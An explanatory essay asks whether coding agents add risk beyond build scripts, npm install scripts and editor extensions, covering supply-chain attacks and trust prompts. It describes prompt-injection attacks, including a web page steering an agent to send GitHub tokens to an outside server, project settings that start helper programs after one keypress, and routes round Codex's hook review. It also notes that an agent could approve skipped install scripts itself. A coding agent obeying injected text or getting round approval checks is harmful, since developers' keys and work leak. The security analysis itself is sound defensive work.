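# Are coding agents riskier than build scripts and package installers?

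## What the claim says and what it assumes

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files and run commands in order to complete a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer starts the agent in a project folder and types a request, such as fixing a failing test. The agent then reads the code, edits it and runs the test, repeating this until the test passes. Coding agents came into everyday use during 2025, and people began to disagree about their safety. An agent usually works on the developer's own computer, where a bad command can destroy or leak passwords, keys and unpublished work.

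Some developers think the alarm about coding agents is out of proportion. For decades, programmers have run build files, package installers and editor add-ons written by strangers, on the same computer and with the same access a coding agent has, and few of them read the code first. These developers see a coding agent as one more program of that sort.

### How strangers' code gets to run

A build script is a file of commands that compiles a project or sets it up on a new machine. The classic kind is the makefile, which lists things to produce and the commands that produce each one. When the developer types "make", the program of that name runs the commands in order. A makefile can delete a folder or upload a file as easily as it can start a compiler.

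Most projects also rely on packages, pieces of code that other people publish for reuse. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, downloads them. A package can include an install script, which the package manager runs during installation (npm did so by default until July 2026). Packages depend on other packages, so one install command may run scripts written by people the developer has never heard of.

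An editor extension is an add-on that runs inside a code editor. The blog post *18 minutes one extension* (2026) compares editor extensions with browser extensions. A browser extension runs in a sandbox, a confined environment, and has to declare its permissions. An editor extension can read and write files, contact the network and start other programs.

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model usually runs on a company's remote servers and produces only text. The harness is software on the developer's machine that sends files to the model, runs the model's commands and controls when to ask a person. At each turn, the harness sends the model the request and everything gathered so far. If the reply contains a command, the harness runs it and includes the output in the next turn. The loop ends when a reply contains no command. In *More On Coding Agents*, a developer calls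 the command-running part a glorified "eval", after the instruction in many programming languages that executes whatever text it receives.

All four tools start with the same powers because desktop operating systems attach permissions mostly to accounts rather than to programs. Whatever a person starts after logging in runs under that person's account, as does anything that program starts. Gyorffy, in *Your coding agent has your keys*, notes that Unix file permissions cannot distinguish a command the developer typed from one the agent issued. He compares this to giving a babysitter the house key, which also opens the drawer with the passports. "User rights" means everything the logged-in account may do, including reading the keys and tokens that let it into other services. A makefile or an agent can do everything that Silo's *The case for sandboxing your dev tools* lists for a hostile install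 script: read the key that opens other machines, send cloud credentials to a stranger, and plant a program that survives a restart.

People could divide their work among several accounts, but Alpert (2025) observes in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that in practice everyone does everything under one. She adds that there is no good way to give a program access to everything on the computer except the password manager, the bank and a few credential files. Still, the shared rights are only a default. In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a developer describes giving Claude its own account, which cannot act as administrator or change files outside its own and shared folders. An agent running under such an account has fewer rights than a makefile that the developer runs by hand.

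### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Developers already run strangers' code with full user rights, and mostly without reading it.
2. A coding agent has those same user rights and no others.
3. So an agent can do no more damage than a malicious build script with the same user rights.
4. So using an agent barely raises a developer's chance of harm.

Step 3, the worst-case claim, is true almost by definition. The operating system checks which account is running a command, not how the command was produced, so it permits a script to do whatever it would permit an agent to do under the same account. People give some agents extra access, such as the password to an email account, but if the agent can read that password from where it is stored, a script under the same account can too.

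Step 4 is the added-risk claim, and it doesn't follow. To see why, let *p* be the chance that a stranger's script or package harms a developer in a given year, and let *q* be the chance of a harm that comes through the agent and would not have happened without it. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one harm is *p* + *q* − *pq*. The worst-case claim fixes the size of the largest loss. It leaves *q* entirely open. Take some invented numbers: with *p* at 1 percent and *q* at 0.1 percent, the total is about 1.1 percent, and the added-risk claim holds. Raise *q* to 5 percent and the total is nearly 6 percent, about six times what it was, though the worst thing that can happen has not changed at all. (An insurer reasons the same way about two drivers of the same car.)

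So the argument also needs the premise that agents open few new routes to harm, which its defenders seldom state. That premise could be true, and an agent that reads a makefile before running it might even lower the total by catching something the developer would have missed. But the argument could still fail if an agent installs more packages than its owner would have, because small chances add up over many installs and raise *p*. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on how often harm occurs, which facts about permissions can't establish.

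### Who argues this way

Mario Zechner wrote pi, a small coding agent that gives the model four tools: one to read files, one to write them, one to edit them and one to run any command. Pi asks for no approval. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, calls the protections in other agents mostly "security theater" and holds that once an agent can write and run code, it is "pretty much game over". His reasons are specific. Cutting off the network would stop an agent from sending data out, but would also leave it mostly useless, and a list of permitted sites has ways around it. Since nobody has found a way to combine access to data, execution of code and a network connection safely, pi "just gives in". Besides, he writes, "Everybody is running in YOLO mode anyways". (The name, from "you only live once", is developers' slang for running an agent with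 no approval step.)

In his security passage, Zechner argues that guardrails on an agent are futile. That is a different claim from saying that the agent is no riskier than the tools developers already had, and the passage does not mention makefiles. He grants the other side's main point, that malicious content in a file or in a command's output can influence what pi does, and he advises anyone uncomfortable with full access to run pi in a container, an isolated environment with access only to the files one puts into it. His later wording is milder. According to a summary by AI Engineer (2026), a conference organizer, he does not consider repetitive confirmations a sufficient security model for everyone.

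His design has spread well beyond his own users because, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains, pi is the agent inside OpenClaw, a popular assistant that takes orders over a chat channel and runs code. Pi's current security page, *Run Pi safely*, is blunter about the danger than the 2025 post. It tells users to treat the model's commands as untrusted, and notes that extensions and package installers run with the same permissions as pi. The project generally doesn't accept security reports about prompt injection (text planted so that a model will take it for an instruction), unless the report demonstrates a bypass of a privilege boundary or access that the local user did not already have. This policy applies the worst-case claim to bug reports. Anthropic reasons similarly about folders that a developer has chosen to trust.

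UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left public on GitHub. It found that developers were giving the agent extensive rights to download web content and to read, write and delete files without asking. This supports Zechner's view that developers are generally permissive more than his claim that "everybody" is running in YOLO mode. The files record particular permissions, and a developer who lets the agent run some commands without asking may still require it to ask about others.

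Other developers defend skipping the checks from experience. In *Claude Code is my computer*, Peter Steinberger, who later created OpenClaw, reported running Claude Code on his ordinary Mac for two months with all permission prompts off and having no incidents. He conceded that a rogue prompt could in theory wreck the system, and kept hourly backups for that reason. Backups can restore deleted files, but they don't help if a key has already been sent off the machine. In *Agentic Coding*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes frequently about these tools, relates that Ronacher told viewers of a talk that turning the prompts off greatly increased productivity. Willison resolved to try it too, but inside a container.

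The most careful defense comes from Fisher, in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, whose title uses the name of the Claude Code switch that turns approvals off. He describes a developer who leaves approvals on. The agent asks to write a script, to run it, and to run it again after a fix. Because the last ten requests were fine, the developer approves the next without thinking, which has the same effect as skipping permissions. Fisher argues that companies don't supervise employees this way. A new colleague writes and runs whatever scripts he likes without approval, and the services those scripts contact check what his account may do. Fisher thinks agents should be treated the same way, with their own credentials and with limits that don't depend on a person staying alert.

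The evidence on approval prompts supports him. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a test that Anthropic ran on 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of participants refused it. Anthropic published its figures in support of a product, but they agree with what others say. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, expect most developers to give in and choose "allow all" sooner or later. Alpert admits that she usually approves requests.

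Fisher's reasoning does not support the added-risk claim. He assumes that an agent can turn "stupid or malicious or both", so he wants to limit what it can reach. If developers generally followed his advice, step 2 of the argument would be false, because the agent would no longer have the developer's rights.

Of these sources, *More On Coding Agents* comes closest to stating the added-risk claim outright, and does so as a rebuke. The writer asks readers whether they are surprised that people worry about piping an installer from the web straight into a command line, whether they would use an application with known security holes of a certain type, and whether they would let a new junior colleague run a few scripts on their computer. For anyone who answers yes to all three, an agent "adds minimal additional risk to your already risky practices". In the notation above, *q* looks small because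 *p* is already large. By the same reasoning, an agent adds more risk for a more careful developer.

### Text that becomes commands

The main reply is that a build script runs what its author wrote, while an agent works out its commands as it goes. It bases them on everything in the model's context at that moment, much of which may come from people the developer never chose to trust.

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *Living dangerously with Claude* that a model receives its trusted instructions and untrusted material joined together as one text, with no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds that agents still cannot reliably separate the developer's instructions from malicious ones in untrusted content. According to the *Security* page of Mistral, a French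 AI company, this content can come from a project file, the output of a command, a web page, a comment on a proposed change, or the body of a bug report. Agents also read instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, when they start in a folder, and they follow these files by design, so malicious instructions there do not need to trick the model. The agent pi loads such files even when the developer declines to trust the folder, unless the developer turns this off.

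Willison advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text into the model's input has full control over what the agent does next. He illustrates this with a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which an agent called OpenHands read a web page that contained a request for help with debugging. Following the request would lead the agent to search the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep secrets, for GitHub access tokens and send what it found to an outside server. The page contained no program, and a developer who opened it in a browser would have lost nothing.

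To do harm through a makefile, a stranger has to control a file that the developer will execute, but through an agent they only need to control something the agent will read. Far more people can write a comment on a bug report than can publish a package that others install. Agents' speed adds to the risk. Vyskočil and colleagues note that an agent may generate malicious code and execute it almost in the same moment. In an unattended run, no person approves each command, so nobody is there to notice. Willison describes leaving Claude Code to work on a difficult installation for forty minutes while he had breakfast, though he had first put it in a fresh container.

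Defenders of the claim can challenge this reply on two points. Build scripts are less fixed than it suggests, since many download further code when they run, and that code can change overnight. People also follow harmful instructions. Willison himself imagines a package whose setup notes tell the reader to fetch some model files with a second package, which steals data. He doubts that any automatic check could protect an agent against this. But a developer following the same notes by hand would type the same command and lose the same data, so it is hard to blame the agent alone for that harm, except to the extent that an agent reads and follows more setup notes in a day than a person does.

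Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test coding agents on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode, a setting in which software vets the agent's actions in place of a person. If that holds up, *q* is much smaller than Willison's rule implies, at least for people who use auto mode, and the added-risk claim is stronger. Willison would like to believe the result but wants independent confirmation first. His caution seems right, because a fixed set of 72 scenarios shows little about an attacker who keeps changing the text until something gets through. The result also does not apply to an agent like pi, which has no such screening by default.

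Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from accidents, in which an agent deletes the wrong files or clears a live database without an attacker being involved. Build scripts have bugs too, but a bug in a makefile stays in the file, so once one person finds it, others can learn of it and fix it. An agent writes new commands each time, so its next mistake may be one that nobody has seen.

### One comparison, two conclusions

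Even if an agent were exactly as risky as a package installer, it would not follow that agents need no extra care. One could equally conclude that developers have been far too careless with package installers. Silo, which appears to be promoting its own sandboxing tool, argues that both need confinement because package managers execute arbitrary code, agents execute arbitrary commands, and attackers are exploiting both. *18 minutes one extension* asks why any developer tool gets full trust by default when browsers gave it up years ago. Npm's decision to stop running install scripts by default also suggests that installers were trusted too much.

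The conclusion depends on whether the risk from build scripts and package installers was tolerable, and comparing them with coding agents cannot settle that. Their record is not reassuring. Vyskočil and colleagues point to two attacks in 2026 alone, on the Axios package in March and on the Mistral client in May, in which malicious code reached developers through packages.

Developers' existing habits are relevant because someone who knowingly accepts a risk for convenience has no obvious ground for refusing an equal risk that brings a greater benefit. But this assumes that the two risks are equal, which is the point in dispute. A developer who starts using an agent also still installs packages, so the agent's risk is added to the existing one.

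There is also a reason to distrust the habit itself. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Rehberger, who borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that when organizations break a safety rule and get away with it, they come to treat the breach as normal. People have cited this idea as part of the explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger sees companies doing the same with the output of language models, taking the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison notices the tendency in himself, as his trust grows each time an agent writes correct code that he did not check.

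Steinberger's two clean months prove little. If agents caused a developer one disaster a year on average, at a steady rate, the developer would have about an 85 percent chance of getting through any two months without one. A developer could also miss a disaster, because a stolen key may leave no sign on the machine it came from.

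## npm install scripts, on by default until July 2026

The argument's first step is that developers already run strangers' code, mostly without reading it. That claim is easiest to test on npm, which comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

### What "npm install" did before version 12

A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs in a file named package.json, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. When a developer typed "npm install", npm first worked out the full set of packages to install. Each listed package has its own package.json, which may name further packages, so npm followed these lists to the end and chose a version of each package. If the range allowed it, npm could choose a version published that morning. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) points out that two people who install the same package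 at different times may therefore receive different code. A lock file, which records the exact versions chosen, prevents this until someone regenerates it.

Next, npm downloaded the chosen versions from its registry, a public online store, and unpacked them into the project's folder. A package's author could include up to three commands, named preinstall, install and postinstall, which npm then ran in that order. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, npm passes each command to the system shell, the same program that runs the commands a developer types, so the scripts did not have to be written in JavaScript. Even if a package had no preinstall or install script, npm ran a build tool, node-gyp, on it if it contained a file named binding.gyp.

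Package authors had good reasons for wanting install scripts. Some packages contain C or C++ code that has to be compiled for the user's machine, and others download a ready-made binary for it. NodeSource's *Why Installing an npm Package Can Execute Code on Your Machine* blames the trust model rather than the feature, because npm let every package run install scripts, whether or not it had anything to compile. In its documentation, npm advises authors almost never to write a preinstall or install script.

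Python's package manager, pip, had a similar design. When Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, described it, pip ran a file named setup.py from each package during installation, and setup.py is an ordinary Python program that can do whatever its author likes. (Many Python packages now come as prebuilt archives, which pip unpacks without running that file.)

A makefile can do as much damage as an install script, but a developer who types "make" is asking for its commands to run and usually knows whose project it is, while someone who typed "npm install" was asking for files. A cautious developer can also read the makefile first, because it is already in the project folder, whereas "npm install" often downloaded install scripts and ran them in one step.

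### How many strangers, and what some of them did

Zimmermann and colleagues mapped the direct and indirect dependencies of the 676,539 packages on npm up to April 2018. For each package, they counted the other packages a user trusts by installing it, and the maintainers, meaning everyone with the right to publish a new version of any of those packages. On average, installing one package meant trusting 79 others and 39 maintainers. The average package depended directly on only 2.8 others in 2018, up from 1.3 in 2011, but those had dependencies of their own, and the total grew much faster than the direct count.

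These figures are eight years old and were rising when the study ended. The 79 packages are those that could have run code during installation. A package without an install script ran nothing, but any maintainer could add one in the next version.

The number of maintainers matters because attackers can take over a maintainer's account. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a one in a thousand chance of being taken over in a given year, independently of the others. With 39 maintainers, the chance that at least one account is taken over is 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8 percent. With 20, roughly what the study found for popular packages, it is about 2 percent. The risk to any one developer is lower, because they would also have to install the package while the bad version is available. Still, the example shows how many very small risks can add up to a noticeable chance of harm from packages,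 called *p* above. Some accounts can also affect far more packages than others. In 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 of them together could affect more than half of all packages on npm.

For his bachelor's thesis, Nikolai Tschacher tested the other half of the premise, that developers don't look at what they install. From late 2015 he uploaded 214 packages to the public registries for Python, Ruby and JavaScript, under names that people were likely to type by mistake, such as a misspelling of Python's popular "requests". Each package contained a program that ran during installation, sent him some basic facts about the computer, and warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package. In two phases lasting about two months altogether, the program ran at 17,289 internet addresses and sent him 45,334 reports. There were more reports than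 addresses partly because pip ran setup.py twice for each installation. Python users accounted for 15,221 of the addresses and npm users for only 525. Edge reports that about 43 percent of the people who installed the packages had administrator rights, and that a few of the addresses belonged to American government and military domains.

The number of addresses only approximates the number of people, since several computers can share an address and automated mirrors probably account for a few of the installs. Still, the people who ran Tschacher's program had not meant to install anything of his, and a glance at the package would have shown them something was wrong. His most popular package, urllib2, had the name of a module already included in Python rather than a misspelled name. Nobody needed to install it, but in almost two weeks it ran at 3,929 addresses.

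Criminals have also used install scripts. In July 2018, according to Zimmermann and colleagues, an attacker obtained the credentials of a maintainer of eslint-scope, a popular package, and released a version whose post-install script tried to send local files to a remote server.

Seven years later, in September 2025, a piece of malware called Shai-Hulud automated the whole process. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* counts it as the first true worm on npm, meaning malware that spreads from one victim to the next on its own. Its post-install script collected environment variables and access tokens for npm, GitHub and cloud services, scanned for secrets, and sent what it found to GitHub repositories the attackers controlled. Then it poisoned other packages. An npm token can let its holder publish new versions of the owner's packages, so each infected maintainer could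 supply the worm with more packages to spread through. Shai-Hulud reached more than 500 packages. A second wave in November moved the theft to the preinstall stage.

Attackers had used a stolen publishing token on the Nx packages a few weeks before the worm appeared, but Shai-Hulud depended on developers typing a command they typed every day rather than on anyone choosing the next target. The worm is strong evidence for the first premise, and also the reason that premise began to go out of date.

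### How the default changed

The problem was known by 10 November 2021, when npm (2021) had a proposal to make install scripts opt-in on the agenda of a public meeting. Until the default changed, developers could turn scripts off with a setting, as security guides recommended, but only if they knew about it.

pnpm, a rival package manager that installs from the same registry, turned dependencies' scripts off by default in version 10. That version came out on 7 January 2025, according to registry dates reported by blog.stephane-robert.info. pnpm 11, released on 28 April 2026, also by default does not install versions published within the last 24 hours. npm turned scripts off by default in version 12, released on 8 July 2026, eighteen months after pnpm did.

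The release notice, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), lists three things that npm used to do automatically and now does only with explicit permission (GitHub owns npm):

- It runs the preinstall, install and postinstall scripts of dependencies, and the automatic node-gyp build described above.
- It fetches dependencies directly from Git repositories, the version-controlled folders in which developers keep source code.
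- It fetches dependencies from other web addresses outside the registry.

The restriction on Git closes a gap that remained even when users turned scripts off with the old setting. When it announced the change, GitHub explained that a dependency fetched from Git could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program with another one, which npm would then run.

The node-gyp build belongs on the list because attackers were already using it. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, describes attacks by a malware family called Miasma. Its packages declared no scripts but contained a small binding.gyp file, which made npm's own build step run the malicious code. Scanners that only checked for declared scripts missed it. Gooding, who writes for Socket, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, estimates that almost every worm and credential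 stealer to hit the registry since late 2025 ran at install time. If she is right, npm 12 removes the main route those attacks used, for people who have it.

Under the new default, npm skips unapproved scripts, finishes the installation and lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. The developer can then approve a package with a command. npm records the approval in the project's package.json, by default for the exact version installed, so it also applies to colleagues who share that file. A refusal covers every version of a package and stays in force even if someone later approves all the other packages at once.

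That last command is an obvious weak point because it approves everything at once. Another is that when npm lists the scripts awaiting approval, it shows the command each one would run but, as Gooding notes, not which files the script reads or whether it contacts the network. Approval for one exact version also lapses when the package is updated, so ApostropheCMS, which makes software for managing websites, considers approval by name alone the practical choice for packages that a project means to keep updating. This spares developers from approving every update, but if an attacker hijacks an approved package, the next version's script runs without a new approval, which is how the eslint-scope attack worked.

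Approving a script also only takes a command, so an agent that finds a package broken because npm skipped its build step could approve the script itself and continue, if its harness lets it run that command without asking.

The new default has not reached everyone. Node.js 24 and 26 come with npm 11, and in July the npm team was still hoping that the Node.js maintainers would move those versions to npm 12. According to npm, install scripts still run under npm 11, which only lists the ones nobody has reviewed. Some projects have tightened npm 11's settings themselves. The WordPress developers put their move to npm 12 on hold, but one of them proposed npm 11 settings that block every dependency's install script.

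### Code that still runs

Blocking install scripts delays when a package's code can first run, but doesn't limit what the code can do once it runs. Edge pointed out in 2016 that even if installing a misspelled package ran nothing, the misspelling would eventually get into somebody's program, which would run the package's code as soon as it imported (loaded) the package.

Node.js offers no protection at that point, by design. NodeSource explains that the Node.js project treats installed packages as trusted code with all the rights of the user who runs them, so it does not count a malicious package as a security flaw in Node.js. In an optional mode, a program needs permission to write files, start other programs or use the network. This helps because blocking network access can keep malicious code from sending out stolen keys. But the permissions cover the whole program, so a developer cannot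 give one package fewer permissions than another, and the Node.js project doesn't promise that the mode will stop a determined attacker.

On 14 July 2026, six days after npm 12 came out, attackers compromised AsyncAPI, a project whose packages help developers describe how programs exchange messages. The attack showed how little they needed install scripts. Microsoft (2026) traced it to the project's GitHub automation. Someone submitted a proposed change, and a badly configured workflow for previewing documentation processed the stranger's code with the project's own privileges. Soon afterwards an attacker was pushing changes from the project's release bot account, although it is unclear from the surviving records how they obtained its credential. Outsiders could hardly have noticed, because the project's normal release process published the poisoned packages with valid certificates of origin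 that named the right repository and workflow. A contributor had demonstrated the weakness in April, and a fix proposed in May was still under review.

The attackers released five poisoned versions of four packages in about an hour and a half. None contained an install script. When a program imported one of them, the injected code started a hidden process that downloaded a larger program. That program was set up to keep running after a restart, and it connected to a server through which the attackers could send it commands. Microsoft saw the first download of the most widely used poisoned version 19 minutes after its release. A project using pnpm 11's one-day wait would not have installed it that soon.

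Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) reports that the malware steals credentials from the infected machine. Microsoft found code for harvesting credentials and tampering with AI tools in the build it analyzed, but both were switched off. Either way, the attackers could run commands on the machine, and Microsoft advises anyone who imported a poisoned version to replace every credential within reach. Datadog says the four packages are downloaded more than 3 million times a week, but the number of victims can't be read from that figure because, as Endor Labs notes, the registry's download counts cover all versions of a package, most of them harmless.

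Semgrep's *Miasma v3 Hit 4 AsyncAPI Packages* notes the missing install scripts and concludes that attackers who switch to imports should reach fewer machines, because an install script runs on every installation and imported code runs only where a program uses the package. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, suggests that npm's new default pushed the attackers to switch. That may be so, but six days is a short time for a new default to change their plans, and many developers were still on npm 11. Microsoft's simpler explanation is that a package that declares no install scripts gets past security tools that look for them, a motive that would have existed without npm 12. Imports should reach fewer machines whatever the motive, but how many fewer depends on the package, since a developer who installs a library in order to use it will usually import it the same day.

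The new defaults apply only to the packages a project depends on, so the project's own install scripts still run. The pnpm documentation lists six that run during an ordinary "pnpm install". A developer who copies a stranger's repository and runs the install command inside it therefore still runs that stranger's commands, and the makefile in the same folder works as before. The npx command, which comes with npm, downloads a package and runs it immediately, so an attacker who controls the package doesn't need an install script.

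None of the attacks described here needed a coding agent. Shai-Hulud and the AsyncAPI malware would have done the same damage on a computer that had never had one. An agent that ran "npm install" or started a program that imported the package would have triggered them just as its owner would have.

The first premise is true, then, and Tschacher's results suggest that the part about not reading is true as well. But the makers of pnpm and npm now treat automatic install scripts as a defect, and they were willing to break some ordinary packages to remove them. A package that needs compiling may now appear to install correctly and then fail when a program tries to use it. *More On Coding Agents* argued that an agent adds little to practices that are already risky, and that argument weakens as the practices improve. Suppose again that strangers' packages give a developer a 1 percent chance of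 harm in a year and that an agent adds 0.1 percentage points. The agent raises the total by about a tenth. If better defaults cut the 1 percent to 0.2 and don't change the agent's risk, the agent raises the total by half. Attackers will undo some of that improvement by moving malicious code from install scripts to code that runs on import, but nobody can say yet how much.

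## The "trust this folder" prompt

By default, npm 12 no longer runs install scripts from a project's dependencies. But files in the project folder can still cause programs to run, sometimes without the developer typing a command. Many projects include settings for development tools, such as which program should check the code for mistakes. These settings come with the project when someone downloads it, so an editor or coding agent that follows them may run a program that a stranger chose.

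Many tools therefore show a trust prompt, which asks whether the developer trusts a folder before the tool loads its settings. Once the developer accepts, a coding agent behaves almost exactly like a build script. The harness starts whatever the settings name, with the developer's user rights, before the model has read anything, so even a model that was excellent at spotting malicious text would make no difference. Instruction files, which the model itself follows, are a separate matter.

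### How an editor came to ask

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, added a trust prompt called Workspace Trust in 2021. Dias (2021) explains why in *Workspace Trust*. "npm install" and "make" both run a project's code, but the editor could also run it in less obvious ways. For instance, after a small edit to a file, it might load a checking program from the project's folder instead of the one the developer had installed. The team kept adding a separate warning for each such case, until Workspace Trust replaced those warnings with one question about whether the user trusts the folder's authors. If the user doesn't, the editor stays in Restricted Mode, which lets them read and edit files but turns off or limits features that might run the project's code.

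The team first tried a quieter design that opened folders in Restricted Mode, marked them as untrusted with small icons, and asked for trust only when a feature needed it. People ignored the notification. In user studies, they thought they had broken the editor and spent their time trying to fix it. So the team chose a dialog that blocks the window until the user answers, and let people trust a parent folder so that they would see the dialog less often. Everything inside a trusted parent folder is also trusted, including any stranger's project that the developer later saves there.

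### Fake job interviews

In 2021, Dias wrote that nobody had yet exploited developers through the editor. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign, Contagious Interview, that has since done so. The attackers, active since at least December 2022, pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies. They take a developer through a convincing hiring process that includes a coding exercise. In one version, the candidate must run an npm package that installs a backdoor, a hidden program through which the attackers can send commands.

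More recently, the attackers have used the editor, Visual Studio Code. A project can define tasks, which are commands the editor runs, usually to build or test the code, and a task can be set to start when the folder opens. When the candidate opened the exercise and accepted the trust prompt, the editor ran a task that fetched the backdoor. Xhaflaire (2026), writing for the security company Jamf, traced the same sequence on a Mac in *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code*. The command ran in the background and kept running after the editor closed, and about eight minutes later the attackers' server sent more code. According to Microsoft, the attackers look for cloud credentials, signing keys, cryptocurrency wallets and password stores.

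The campaign also spreads through its victims. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* reports that infected projects often carry the malware in two places. The task targets people who open the folder in Visual Studio Code, and code hidden in the program targets anyone who builds or runs it. In March 2026, Trend Micro found more than 750 infected repositories and more than 500 malicious tasks.

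Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) recounts a long argument that Jamf's report set off on Hacker News. Daniel Imms, who works on VS Code, replied that the trust prompt was the protection, and that people who say they trust a stranger's folder have switched it off themselves. Critics answered that users click through such warnings. One had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode was. Imms granted some of this and said people open folders just to make a quick edit or look at a log.

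On 4 February 2026, Visual Studio Code 1.109 turned automatic tasks off by default (*January 2026 (version 1.109)*, 2026). Imms had already warned that this would block only one way for a trusted folder's code to run, because extensions can also run it and the editor cannot tell in advance what they will do.

### Four agents and one keypress

Coding agents adopted both the project settings and the trust prompt. Many can use helper programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to outside tools such as a database. A project can list its helpers in a file in its folder. Some helpers run on a remote server, but a local one is an ordinary program that the harness starts on the developer's machine.

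*TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, tested whether a stranger's project could start its own helper this way. The researcher, Rony Utevsky, built a project with two small settings files, one that defined the helper and one that approved it in advance on the developer's behalf. If a developer copied the project, started Claude Code in the folder and pressed Enter at the trust prompt, the helper ran before the developer typed any request. Utevsky's helper only opened the calculator, but a real attacker's could read the developer's keys and the source code of other projects, or keep a connection open for further commands.

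Adversa AI then tried the same thing on three other agents that run in the terminal, and it worked on all of them. In each case the preselected answer was to trust the folder. The agents differed in what they told the developer first:

| Agent | Mentions helper programs | Lists them by name | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes, I trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
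| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI's prompt is the most informative, although an attacker chooses the helper names it lists. Adversa AI expects attackers to pick something like "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code. A developer can look up that name in the project's files, but can't tell from the name alone what the helper will do.

Until version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that the project's MCP file could execute code, and it let developers trust the folder but leave the helpers off. In version 2.1.129, which Adversa AI tested, the prompt read "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and then explained that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A developer who read it to the end had some warning that code might run, but no warning that a program could start at once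 or read files anywhere in the account.

Adversa AI also points to an inconsistency in Claude Code's warnings. If a project's settings try to turn off approval prompts, a second warning appears in red, with "No, exit" preselected. No second warning appears if a project starts its own helpers. Turning off approvals matters only once the model decides to act, but a helper runs whatever the model does.

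### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, which defines the attacks a product is supposed to withstand. According to Adversa AI's account of the reply, Anthropic regards the trust prompt as the security boundary for all of a project's settings. A developer who accepts it consents to the whole configuration, including the file that defines the helpers and the file that approves them. Anthropic contrasted this with a flaw it fixed in October 2025, which let a project's helpers start before the developer had answered the prompt. In its view, that flaw crossed the boundary, but starting a helper after the developer accepts is intended behavior. As for the red warning, Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the warning adds a layer of defense on one of them but doesn't imply that the other lacks a boundary.

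Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users' consent is not informed. In its view, a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside, and doesn't expect a program to start immediately and reach files elsewhere. Anthropic did not respond to Help Net Security's request for comment for *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

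Anthropic's position applies the worst-case claim to a folder. A developer who types "make" in a stranger's project has also consented to everything in the makefile, and people don't report that as a flaw in make. But the prompt protects users only to the extent that they answer it well. Adversa AI offers no study of how people understood the prompt, so its claim about a "reasonable user" is a guess, though the Visual Studio Code team's trials make it plausible.

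A better-worded prompt might not help much either. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, most participants approved a plainly dangerous command even though they could read it on the screen. Adversa AI's other main proposal looks stronger because it doesn't depend on users reading anything. It would have Claude Code ignore a project's attempt to approve its own helpers and accept those approvals only from settings kept outside the folder. Anthropic already does this for some other settings. In January 2026, for example, it stopped projects from redirecting the agent's traffic to another server.

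Organizations can impose the same rule with centrally managed settings, which a project cannot override. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that he had rarely seen companies use these settings securely.

### Codex's second question

OpenAI's Codex adds a separate check for hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

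Datadog Security Labs traces how the check developed. Codex 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from projects the user had not trusted. Since version 0.129.0, Codex also takes a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. Changing the definition changes the fingerprint, so the user has to review the hook again. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Hooks that an organization manages centrally are exempt.

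The fingerprint covers the definition but not the files it refers to. If a hook runs a script in the folder, the user approves only the line that starts the script, so someone could later change the script without triggering a new review.

Datadog Security Labs then looked for ways around the check. In Codex, a trusted project could still define a local MCP helper, which started without a second review when the project opened. Claude Code has no equivalent hook review. It runs Git at startup to collect information about a project, and the test project's settings made Claude Code run a program from the folder instead, without using a hook or helper. That program recorded that it had run and then passed the request to the real Git, so Claude Code continued normally. Neither route needed a reply from the model or the developer's approval of a command.

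A developer who inspects a folder has to find every place a program could be hidden, and the researchers conclude that no checklist can guarantee this. They advise developers to treat trusting a project "like running its setup script" and to open unfamiliar projects only in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Datadog is developing a product that detects such attacks, but developers can follow this advice without it.

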